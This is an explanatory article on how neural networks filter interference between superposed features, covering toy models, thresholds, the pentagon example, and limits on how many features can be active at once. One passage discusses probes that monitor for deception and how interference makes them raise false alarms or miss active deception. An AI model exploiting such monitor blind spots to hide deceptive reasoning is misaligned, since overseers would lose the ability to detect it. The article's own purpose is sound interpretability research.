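# How neural networks filter interference between overlapping features, and how the filtering fails when many features are active

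## Features, interference and what density means

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share dimensions, so a reading of one feature picks up traces of any others that are active on the same input. Researchers call these traces interference, or crosstalk. Small networks trained on synthetic data learn to remove most of it with a threshold that sets small readings to zero. How well this filter works depends on how many features are active at once, and the best-known analysis of it concentrates on inputs with only one active feature.

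### Features as directions

A network layer turns each input into a list of d numbers, called the activation vector, where d is the layer's width. "Neuron" usually means a single entry of that list, at least in layers that apply a nonlinear function to every entry. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog's snout".

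Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes how this pushed researchers away from single neurons and towards other units. The usual alternative is a direction in activation space. On this view, feature i has a direction wᵢ and, on a given input, a strength xᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation vector h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The classic example comes from word embeddings, vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

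This idea is known as the linear representation hypothesis. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Elhage, Hume and colleagues popularised the phrase in machine learning with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an Anthropic-led study that became the starting point for most later research on interference. The word "feature" is harder to define than the hypothesis suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, or as properties that humans can understand. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behaviour in relation to it. They also caution that a direction that can make a model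 refuse or accept requests need not be the only way the model represents refusal. Treating features as directions is therefore an approximation, but it makes interference easy to calculate.

### Why readings interfere

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if the number of features, n, is larger than d, some of their directions must overlap. For directions of length 1, the dot product measures the overlap. It is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. The number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d, but by the Welch bound, the largest overlap, ignoring sign, is at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is about 0.03.

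The readout of a feature is the score obtained by projecting the activation vector on a direction, before any threshold. Using the feature's own direction, and writing h as a sum of active features, gives

wᵢ · h = ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, with the sum running over every j other than i.

The first term is the signal, and the second is the interference. Every other active feature adds its strength times its overlap with feature i to the interference, while inactive features add nothing. The same directions can therefore give a clean readout on one input and a poor one on another.

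*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours. It places red, green and blue in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair overlaps by −1/2. Pure red at strength 1 then gives readouts of 1 for red and −1/2 for the other two, and discarding the negative values recovers the colour exactly. Red and green together, each at strength 1, give readouts of 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue, so discarding the negative value leaves the right two colours at half their strength. The method fails when all three colours are present. A medium salmon (red 1, green 2/3, blue 2/3) produces the same activation vector as a dark red (red 1/3 and nothing else), so no readout can distinguish the two.

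Interference can be helpful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. In these networks, "December" adds to the readout for "Christmas", which helps because the two words tend to occur together. Most of the theory assumes that features occur independently, in which case interference is essentially noise.

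### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to find out whether a network would store more features than it has dimensions if training gave it a reason to do so. In a real network nobody knows the true features in advance, so they made up their own. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is independently zero with a high probability, 1 − p, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list to d numbers and then tries to restore it:

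h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared difference between xᵢ and x′ᵢ, weighted by each feature's importance and summed over all features and inputs. Many later studies give every feature the same importance.

The matrix W has one column per feature, and column i is the direction wᵢ. Training therefore sets both the angles between these directions and their lengths. A length near 1 means that the model represents the feature, and a length near 0 means that it has dropped the feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, computes all n readouts at once. Using one matrix for both steps makes clear which direction belongs to which feature. The bias b adds a constant to each readout. For a dropped feature, a positive bias lets the model output the feature's average value. For a represented feature, a negative bias pushes small interference below zero. ReLU, which replaces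 negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, then removes this interference.

Without the ReLU, the model does best by keeping the d most important features at right angles and dropping the rest, however rare the features are. The ReLU lets the model keep more features as they become rarer. In an experiment with five features and two dimensions, the model kept only two features when all five were always active. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

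*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, which shows how much of the gain comes from the nonlinear step. Two features, each either on (1) or off (0), are stored in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, unless both are on, in which case they cancel and both readings are 0. If each feature is on 1% of the time, this happens on one input in 10,000, and the ReLU readings account for about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are.

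### Packing ratio, rarity and density

Discussions of superposition often call features "sparse" or a layer "crowded", but these words can refer to several quantities. The packing ratio, n/d, is the number of features per dimension and describes what the layer can represent over all inputs. The activation probability, p, is the probability that a given feature is active on an input. The number of features active on an input, k, averages pn when all features are equally common. Dividing k by the layer's width, d, gives the feature density, k/d, which measures how crowded the layer is on that input.

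Many features can be active at once even when each one is rare. Suppose there are n = 100,000 features and each is active on a fraction p = 0.001 of inputs. The average input then has 100 active features, and if the features occur independently, nearly every input has between 70 and 130.

| Setting | n | d | p | n/d | Average k | Average k/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon toy model | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
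| Small layer, rare features | 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Large layer, rare features | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Wider layer, same features | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 100 | 0.01 |

The difference between p and k affects how far the original explanation of the filter applies. Elhage and colleagues split the loss into terms for inputs with no active features, one, two and so on, and pointed out that the first two terms dominate as p approaches zero. They then analysed the term for one active feature, where a ReLU keeps negative interference from adding to the loss. This reasoning holds if n stays fixed while p shrinks. About 92% of inputs in the pentagon model have at most one active feature, but in a layer with 100,000 features and p = 0.001, fewer than one in 10⁴¹ do.

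Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the toy model with 10,000 features, an average of 50 of them active, and approximated the interference on a readout as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. When the model represents every feature, the variance of this noise is k × (n − d) / (d(n − 1)) times the average squared strength of an active feature, where n is the number of features, d is the number of dimensions and k is the average number of active features. If n is much larger than d, the variance is close to k/d times the average squared strength, so the packing ratio n/d has little effect. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 at the same k and d increases the variance by about 11%.

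For the large layer in the table, with all active features at strength 1, a single active feature disturbs the other readouts by about 0.03, and a hundred disturb them by about 0.31. With a hundred active, on the bell-curve approximation, about 135 of the nearly 100,000 inactive features would read above 0.94, close to the signal of 1 from an active feature, so these false readings would outnumber the active features.

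Density alone does not determine how well training can control interference. The small and large layers in the table have the same packing ratio, p and average density, and the formula gives them the same typical interference when k is at its average. But in the small layer, the interference on a typical input comes from one or two features, and training can arrange a handful of directions so that most of these individual overlaps are negative or fall below the threshold. In the large layer, the interference is the sum of a hundred small contributions, and no arrangement can control all the combinations that occur. Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish models with few active features and few dimensions, where the geometry of a few vectors determines the result, from large models, which have to be described statistically.

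So a filter that works with about one active feature per input may or may not work with dozens or hundreds. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Why it matters for reading a network

Researchers increasingly want to read features from a model's activations to catch problems that its output does not reveal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this work partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Suppose a monitor projects activations on a direction associated with deception and raises an alarm when the score is high. Interference can raise the score when the feature is inactive, causing a false positive, or lower it when the feature is active, causing a miss. Elhage and colleagues warned of a similar problem with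 comparing an input's activations to those of known deceptive examples, since unrelated features may have directions that point partly the same way.

A poor reading can also mislead in the other direction. In the example with two features in one number, a researcher who tried only linear readouts would find half of the variance missing and might conclude that the network barely represented the feature, even though a network with a ReLU could read it almost perfectly.

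Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes that superposition explains polysemantic neurons. He argues that ordinary and mostly fixable issues caused them in the early models that researchers studied, and estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers this work solid but overstated in some ways. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, interference remains. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, all layers read from and write to a shared vector called the residual stream. A layer typically has many more neurons than this vector has dimensions, so even if every neuron had exactly one meaning and wrote it to the stream in its own direction, those directions would have to overlap.

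### What the different kinds of evidence can settle

Mathematical results give the clearest limits, but only under their assumptions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, for example, consider features that are either on or off and require support recovery, which means identifying exactly which features are active, but not their strengths. They prove some results for random inputs, where each feature is active with probability p, and others for every possible input with at most k active features. The guarantee for every input is much stronger, so it holds only with fewer active features. Neither kind of result shows that training will find suitable directions.

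Trained toy models can show that, and because the true features are known, researchers can count every error. However, the models' independent random inputs do not reproduce the unequal frequencies of real features or the patterns in which they occur together. Most toy models also only store features and read them back. Experiments and theorems on computation examine networks that calculate something new from overlapping features and pass the result, including any errors, through further layers.

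Only measurements on language models can establish how many features are active in practice and whether real networks filter interference in the same way. The true features are unknown, so researchers estimate them, often with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The estimate of k therefore depends partly on the dictionary. These estimates also need care because Shi and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

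## How a threshold removes interference

In the toy model, a negative bias followed by a ReLU acts as a threshold on each readout. With a bias of −0.3, for example, a readout of 0.2 becomes 0 and a readout of 1 becomes 0.7. This removes small interference but also weakens the signal.

### One active feature

Inputs with a single active feature are the easiest to analyse. Nothing interferes with the active feature, and each inactive feature picks up interference from only one source. When the active feature has strength 1, Elhage and colleagues write the loss for these inputs as

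L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

Here i is the active feature, j runs over all the others, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The single sum measures how far the active feature's output is from 1. The double sum adds up the false outputs of the inactive features, which should all be 0.

A linear model has almost the same loss, except that the double sum contains (wᵢ · wⱼ)², so positive and negative overlaps of the same size increase the loss equally. With a ReLU, the sign matters. If two directions overlap by −0.8 and the bias is 0, the inactive feature has a readout of −0.8, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, 0. Elhage and colleagues therefore call negative interference "free" when only one feature is active. An overlap of +0.3 still produces a false output of 0.3. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlaps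 as the harmful kind because they can make an absent feature appear present.

The threshold removes negative interference, but a space with d dimensions has room for at most 2d directions without any positive overlap, arranged as d perpendicular pairs of opposite directions. In a plane the limit is four, so a fifth feature has to overlap positively with at least one of the others. This fits the experiment with five features and two dimensions, in which the trained model kept four features as two opposite pairs when features were moderately rare.

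A negative bias can cancel positive interference. If the overlap is +0.3 and the bias is −0.3, the inactive feature's output is ReLU(0), which is 0, so this interference also causes no error. The negative bias does no harm when no features are active, because each output is then ReLU(bᵢ), and only a positive bias causes an error.

### What the bias costs

The bias applies to every readout, including the correct one. A lone feature of strength 1 with a direction of length 1 has an output of 1 + b, which is too low because b is negative. The model can raise the output back to 1 by lengthening the directions, but this also increases the interference, so the bias has to become more negative.

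Suppose the largest positive overlap between directions of length 1 is c, and the model scales every direction to a squared length of s. When only one feature is active, with strength 1, its readout is s and the largest interference it causes is sc. To recover the feature exactly and remove all the interference, the model needs a bias b such that s + b = 1 and sc + b = 0, so s = 1/(1 − c) and b = −c/(1 − c). An overlap of 0.1 requires a squared length of 1.11 and a bias of −0.11, while an overlap of 0.9 requires a squared length of 10 and a bias of −9.

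*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives this construction for n features spaced evenly around a circle. If each feature is either on or off and exactly one is on at a time, two dimensions can hold any number of features and a ReLU can recover them all exactly, so the packing ratio n/d has no upper limit in principle.

The outputs become very sensitive to small changes in a feature's strength. For 100 features on a circle, the squared length is about 507 and the bias is about −506, so each output is a small difference between two large numbers. If a feature has strength 0.999 instead of 1, its output falls to about 0.49.

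Varying feature strengths cause a related problem even when the overlaps are small. The bias subtracts a constant, while longer directions multiply the signal, so the two cannot cancel at every strength. Guo and colleagues calculated the best compromise for large toy models whose width far exceeds the number of active features, with feature strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. For 10,000 features with an average of 50 active, their equation gives a bias about 2.4 standard deviations of the interference below zero. The best increase in length restores only three-quarters of what the bias subtracts from a feature of average strength, because restoring all of it would overstate the stronger features too much.

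### Two features on one axis

In the earlier example, two features, each either on (1) or off (0), share a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and the filter needs no bias. ReLU(h) recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂ unless both features are on, in which case both outputs are 0.

If each feature is independently on with probability p, this happens with probability p². Each output is then wrong by 1, so its mean squared error is p². A feature that is on with probability p has variance p(1 − p). R², the share of this variance that a readout accounts for, is

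R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

The best linear readout of the first feature is h/2 + p. When only the first feature is on, this gives ½ + p instead of 1, and when only the second is on, it gives p − ½ instead of 0. A steeper slope would improve the first estimate but worsen the second. The R² of this readout is ½ for every p, which is the limit that Shi and colleagues found.

| p | Inputs with both features on | R² of ReLU readout | R² of best linear readout |
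|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.990 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.571 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0 | 0.5 |

The ReLU readout loses its advantage at p = 1/3, and at p = 0.5 it does no better than always guessing the average. Even when features are rare and the readout scores well, it misses an active feature whenever the other one is also active. At p = 0.1, it therefore misses a feature in one of every ten cases where that feature is active.

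Sharing the axis is worthwhile only if it produces less error than using the whole axis for one feature and dropping the other. Shi and colleagues compare the two options when the model outputs 0 for the dropped feature. The total error is then p without sharing and 2p² with sharing, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. With a positive bias, the model can instead output the dropped feature's average value. This reduces the error without sharing to p(1 − p), so sharing is better only when p is below 1/3.

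The same comparison explains why superposition appears in models with many rare features. Guo and colleagues start with d features at right angles and add one more, pointing in the opposite direction to an existing feature. The benefit is proportional to p and the additional error is proportional to p², so representing only d features is never optimal when the features are independent and sufficiently rare.

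### Five features in a plane

The pentagon shows what happens when the model needs a bias as well. Call the features A to E, in order around the pentagon, and give each a direction of length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.309. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.809. A bias of −0.309 cancels the interference between neighbours, and dividing by 0.691 restores the strength of a lone feature:

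x′ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h − 0.309) / 0.691

This is the same as Gurnee and colleagues' construction with n = 5, where the rescaling is part of the weights. The table gives the outputs when every active feature has strength 1.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
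| A, B, D | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the output is exactly right. When two neighbours are active, each adds 0.309 to the other's readout. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this effect with a readout of 1.31 instead of 1. After the bias and rescaling, both features are about 45% too strong, but the outputs for all other features are still zero.

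The result is much worse when A and C are both active. Their interference, which is harmless when only one feature is active, lowers the readout of each from 1 to 0.191. That is below the threshold, so both outputs are zero. B lies between A and C and picks up 0.309 from each, so its readout is 0.618 and its output is about 0.45, even though B is absent.

When all five features are active, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is for an empty input. The triangle of three features has the same weakness. Shi and colleagues point out that if all three are active at equal strength, h is zero however large that strength is, so the error has no upper limit.

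The threshold identifies the right set of features on 16 of the 32 possible on-off inputs: the empty one, the five single features, the five neighbouring pairs and the five sets of three in a row. The other 16 inputs are rare when features are seldom active. If each feature is active with probability 0.1, the threshold finds the right set on about 96% of inputs, compared with 75% at 0.3 and 50% at 0.5.

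These calculations use features that are either on or off. The features in the original toy model vary in strength, which changes the best bias. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact loss for inputs with one active feature whose strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the active direction has a positive overlap a with another, and the bias b lies between −a and 0, the average squared false output is (a + b)³ / (3a). A bias that cancels half of the overlap removes seven-eighths of this error. Cancelling the other half removes only the remaining eighth, while damaging the signal further.

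By their formula, a pentagon without a bias leaves each feature with at least 16% of the error that dropping it would cause. A bias that fully cancels the interference between neighbours brings this down to 7.9%. The lowest error, 4.7%, comes from a squared length of about 1.37 and a bias of about −0.28. This bias removes only two-thirds of the interference from a neighbour at full strength, so the best filter lets some interference through even when only one feature is active. It also erases features with a strength below about 0.2.

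Without a bias, the best pentagon has directions with a squared length of only 0.84. This makes each feature's output too weak, but it also reduces the interference the feature causes. There is a similar tradeoff in a network from *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), which was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. When one feature is active, the output for that feature is about 81% of the correct value, which limits the leakage into the outputs of the many inactive features.

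### Four kinds of failure

The pentagon provides an example of each way in which a filter can fail:

- A false positive is an inactive feature with an output above zero, such as B when A and C are active.
- A miss is an active feature with an output of zero, such as A and C on the same input.
- A wrong strength is an output above zero for an active feature that differs from its true value, such as 1.45 for A when B is also active.
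- A collision occurs when two different sets of feature values produce the same activation vector, such as all five features and none.

A more negative bias can remove false positives. The bias would have to be −0.618 to silence B when A and C are active. A lone feature of strength 1 would then have an output of only 0.382 before rescaling, and any lone feature weaker than 0.618 would produce no output. After rescaling, the outputs of two active neighbours would rise from 1.45 to about 1.81.

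Moving the bias closer to zero can prevent some misses. A lone feature of strength 0.25 falls below the threshold of 0.309 but would pass a threshold of 0.2. However, the lower threshold would also let each strong feature produce false positives in its two neighbours. The choice of bias is therefore a trade-off between misses and false positives, and the best setting depends on how common weak features are and how much each error matters.

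No bias can recover A and C when they are active together. A's readout on that input is only 0.191, lower than its readout of 0.309 when B alone is active and A is absent. Any threshold low enough to detect A in the first case would also falsely detect it in the second. A threshold can separate active from inactive only if a feature's lowest readout when present exceeds its highest readout when absent. In a wide layer, the number of features that can be active before this condition fails depends on the sum of many small overlaps.

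The bias also cannot correct wrong strengths in this example. A has a readout of 1 when it is active alone and 1.309 when a neighbour is also active, but the output should be 1 in both cases. A ReLU rises in a straight line above the threshold, so different readouts there always give different outputs. If the features are simply on or off, also capping outputs at 1 would solve the problem. The problem does not arise in support recovery, which ignores strengths.

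A collision is a different problem because it occurs in the activation vector itself. Two inputs produce the same vector, so neither a different bias nor a more elaborate decoder can separate them. Whether two inputs collide can depend on which strengths are possible. For example, the directions of A and C add up to 0.618 times the direction of B, so A and C both at strength 1 produce the same vector as B alone at 0.618. If every feature is either 0 or 1, B cannot have that strength, and a suitable decoder could infer that A and C are active. If strengths vary, B at 0.618 is a possible input, and no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

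With on-off features, the only two inputs in the pentagon that produce the same activation vector are all five features and none. A decoder that looked up each vector in a list could identify the other 30 inputs, while the threshold gets only 15 of those right. Much of the information the threshold loses is therefore still in the activation vector. With varying strengths, any pair of non-neighbours produces a vector that a single feature or a pair of neighbours could also produce, so much of what the threshold loses in this case cannot be recovered from the activation vector.

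### One feature active, or both

In both examples, the filter works well when only one of two overlapping features is active, and poorly when both are. Gurnee and colleagues call the first case alternating interference and the second simultaneous interference.

Alternating interference occurs when only one of two overlapping features is active. If each feature is active independently with probability p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is close to 2p when p is small. The active feature has a high readout, and the overlap gives the inactive feature a lower one. A threshold between the two values separates them.

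Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are active, which happens with probability p². If their directions overlap positively, the readout is higher than it would be for one feature alone. The filter has to treat both of these levels as "present" while treating the lower readout from interference alone as "absent", and a single threshold cannot correct the inflated strength. If the directions overlap negatively, the readout of a present feature may fall as low as that of an absent one, and a single threshold may miss the feature.

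At p = 0.01, exactly one of two features is active on 1.98% of inputs, which can cause alternating interference, and both are active on 0.01%, which can cause simultaneous interference. Making features ten times rarer makes the first case about ten times rarer and the second a hundred times rarer. The benefit of representing a feature also falls tenfold. In a linear model, alternating interference causes errors too, so the error from interference falls at about the same rate as the benefit, and rarity gives superposition no advantage. If a filter removes most alternating interference, the remaining error falls much faster than the benefit. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the error from simultaneous interference mainly determines whether features share dimensions.

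Interference is easiest to filter when features never occur together, as with the word pairs that Gurnee and colleagues use as an example. No position in a text can complete both "social security" and "prime factors", so detectors for the two can overlap without simultaneous interference. Word pairs are also either present or absent. When features vary in strength, even alternating interference is hard to remove, because a weak signal from the right feature can look the same as strong interference from another.

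Correlated features are active together more often than the p² expected of independent features, but some of the resulting interference can be helpful, as with "December" and "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues describe how a ReLU with a negative bias can remove the harmful interference.

The probability p² also applies to only one particular pair of features, and a large layer contains many pairs. With 100,000 independent features and p = 0.001, any two given features are active together on one input in a million, but an average input contains about 5,000 pairs of active features. The amount of interference depends on how many of these pairs overlap appreciably. Elhage and colleagues observed that features in their toy models often form small groups, with each group at right angles to the others. Interference then stays inside each group, and inputs with one active feature per group remain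 easy to filter even if many groups are active. This arrangement limits how many features the layer can store. A layer made entirely of pentagons, each holding five features in two dimensions, has a packing ratio of 2.5 features per dimension. In a layer with a ratio of 100, each feature has to overlap with many others.

### Smooth activations

Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU. A common one is GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a random number from a standard bell curve is below z. For large positive inputs, this probability is almost 1, so GELU behaves like ReLU, and for large negative inputs the output is almost 0. In between, GELU has no sharp corner where it could cut off interference.

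GELU roughly halves inputs near zero, whether positive or negative. It turns 0.1 into 0.054 and −0.1 into −0.046, whereas ReLU would turn −0.1 into 0. GELU's output is lowest, about −0.17, at an input of about −0.75, and is still about −0.05 at an input of −2. So when a negative bias pushes interference slightly below zero, GELU passes a small negative value to the next step.

Replacing ReLU with GELU in the pentagon, with the weights and bias unchanged, lowers the output of a lone feature from 1 to 0.84. Its two neighbours still output 0 because their inputs are exactly 0, but the two features further away now output about −0.09. A network can sharpen the filter by using larger weights and biases and scaling the result down afterwards. If the GELU's inputs are multiplied by ten and its outputs are divided by ten, the lone feature's output is 1 to many decimal places, and no inactive feature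 can have an output below −0.017.

Gurnee and colleagues treat GELU as a ReLU for most purposes. They also speculate that its curved region, which is roughly quadratic near zero, may help networks compute more complex functions. If so, some networks may use the range of inputs in which GELU filters interference least effectively.

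## How many active features one threshold can separate

The pentagon has few enough on-off inputs to check each one. A wide layer has far too many, but simple statistics predict how large its interference becomes, and therefore how many features can be active before one threshold stops separating them from the inactive ones.

### The size of the interference

The interference variance of about k/d given earlier follows if each feature has a random direction of length 1. Positive and negative overlaps are then equally likely, so the average overlap between two directions is 0. The squared overlaps of any direction with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, so the average squared overlap is 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d in size.

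When k features are active, each at strength 1, the readout of an inactive feature is the sum of its overlaps with those k features. The overlaps are independent, so their variances add up to k/d, and the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d). The readout of an active feature is 1 plus its overlaps with the other k − 1 active features, so it varies around 1 by almost the same amount.

A bell curve describes these sums well. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution for directions whose entries are random draws from a bell curve, scaled so that each direction's length is close to 1. An inactive feature's direction is independent of the activation vector h, so once h is fixed, the readouts of the inactive features are independent draws from a single bell curve with standard deviation ‖h‖/√d. The squared length of h is about k, so this standard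 deviation is again about √(k/d).

The number of features, n, does not appear in this formula, but every inactive feature is another chance for interference to cross the threshold.

### Where one threshold fails

In a layer with d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, a threshold of 0.5 is halfway between the average readouts of inactive and active features. With 10 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an inactive feature crosses the threshold only if its interference is more than five standard deviations above average. The chance of this is about 3 in 10 million. Over nearly 100,000 inactive features, there are on average about 0.03 false positives per input, or one every 35 inputs.

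With 20 active features, the expected number of false positives is 20, as many as there are true features. With 50, it is about 1,270. Going from 10 to 20 active features increases the typical interference by only 41% but multiplies the false positives by about 700, because the tail of a bell curve falls off steeply.

With 50 active features, raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves about 17 false positives but misses about 9 of the active features. Raising it to 0.95 leaves only about one false positive but misses about 20. The table compares the threshold of 0.5 with the one that makes the fewest errors for each k, counting false positives and misses equally.

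| k | Standard deviation | False positives at 0.5 | Misses at 0.5 | Best threshold | False positives at best | Misses at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | under 0.001 | 0.60 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 20 | 0.003 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 195 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 1,270 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 4 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 5,690 | 6 | 1.19 | 8 | 73 |

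At k = 20, a better threshold removes nearly all the errors. At k = 50, no threshold brings the expected number of errors below about 19. At k = 100, the best threshold is higher than the average readout of an active feature, so only about 27 of the 100 active features exceed it. The readouts of active and inactive features overlap so much that changing the bias only exchanges missed features for false positives, or the reverse.

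The best threshold also depends on k, but a trained bias is the same for every input. If the features are independent and 10 are active on average, about 14% of inputs have 14 or more active. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter then produces about 0.6 false positives per input on average, 20 times as many as when exactly 10 features are active. Almost nine-tenths of these false positives come from the inputs with 14 or more active features. Estimates based only on the average number of active features can therefore be too low.

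Many networks rescale the activation vector to a fixed length before the next layer reads it. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that this leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged. Rescaling does change how a fixed threshold fails. If h always has length √d, the interference has a standard deviation of about 1 for every k, and the signal from each active feature is about √(d/k). In the example, the signal falls from 10 with 10 active features to 4.5 with 50. A threshold of 5 lets through about 0.03 false positives in both cases, but it misses about 35 of the 50 active features in the second. Without rescaling, a fixed threshold of 0.5 mostly produces false positives when many features are active, so rescaling changes the main error from false positives to misses.

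Associative memories, networks that recall a stored pattern from a damaged copy, have a similar limit. In the standard example, the Hopfield network, N two-state units store M patterns in the strengths of their connections. During recall, each unit receives a signal from the right pattern and crosstalk from the other patterns, and sets its state by comparing the total with a threshold. For random patterns, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about √(M/N) relative to the signal, so M/N plays the same role as k/d. Recall fails abruptly once M exceeds about 0.14N. Feedback makes this failure sharper than that of a single threshold, because each wrong unit adds to the crosstalk on the others in the next step. The exact capacity also depends on how many errors one accepts, and Li and colleagues cite 1987 work on these memories for this point.

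### A rule of thumb and a dispute about it

The largest of n independent draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. For n = 100,000 this is 4.8. To keep every inactive readout below a threshold t, the layer therefore needs √(2 ln n) × √(k/d) to be less than t, which means

k < t² d / (2 ln n).

With t = ½, the limit is d/(8 ln n), or about 11 active features in the example. A higher threshold allows more, until missed features become the limiting factor. The general formula of Li and colleagues, applied to single features, gives a required width of about 2k(√(ln n) + √(ln k))² at the best threshold. In the example, this allows about 19 active features with a threshold of 0.66, which agrees well with the table.

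Readers in an online discussion of superposition also disputed the expression d/(8 ln n). The original argument used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which describes how well d dimensions can preserve the geometry of a much larger space, to estimate the typical overlap between two features as √(8 ln n / d). It then multiplied this overlap by √k for k active features and required the result to be smaller than the signal. One reader objected that the typical overlap of two random directions is only 1/√d. Without the factor of 8 ln n, the same argument allows up to d active features. Another reader pointed out that for 100 features in 100 dimensions, the formula allows only two to be active, even though 100 perpendicular directions would let all 100 be active without interference.

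The first objection is correct about the typical overlap. The lemma concerns the worst overlap among all pairs of directions, and the argument's author accepted that this was the wrong quantity to add up. But the larger limit is far too high if a threshold has to classify every feature correctly. With k = d, the interference on each readout is typically as large as the signal, and about 31% of the inactive features read above 0.5, which would be more than 30,000 false positives in the example. The limit still needs the logarithm because the threshold has to work for all n readouts at once, and it needs the factor of 8 when the threshold is half the signal. The original formula was therefore about right for this purpose, although its derivation was wrong. The second objection is also correct, because the formula assumes random directions, and a layer with no more features than dimensions can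 separate more active features than the formula predicts.

Part of the disagreement came from mixing typical-case and worst-case reasoning. Typical-case reasoning assumes that the active features are a random selection and allows a small chance of failure. Worst-case reasoning requires the readout to work for every possible selection, including one in which all the overlaps add up.

### Guarantees for typical inputs

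Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a typical-case result for on-off features, each active independently with probability p. They choose the bias

bᵢ = −½‖wᵢ‖² − p Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ), with the sum running over every j other than i.

The first part puts the threshold halfway between 0 and the signal. The second part subtracts the average interference on feature i. If all the directions have length 1 and add up to zero, every feature gets the same bias, −½ + p. With this choice, the number that enters the ReLU is

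‖wᵢ‖² (xᵢ − ½) + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)(xⱼ − p).

The first term is ½‖wᵢ‖² if the feature is active and −½‖wᵢ‖² if it is not. The second term is the interference minus its average. If the second term's absolute value is less than ½‖wᵢ‖², the ReLU's output is positive for an active feature and zero for an inactive one.

The proof then applies Bernstein's inequality to one feature's readout. The inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent terms is far from its average, given the sum's variance and the size of its largest possible term. The union bound extends the result to all n features, since the probability that at least one readout goes wrong is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities. Bernstein's bound shrinks exponentially as d/k grows, so for a fixed k, the width d only has to grow logarithmically with n to offset the multiplication by n.

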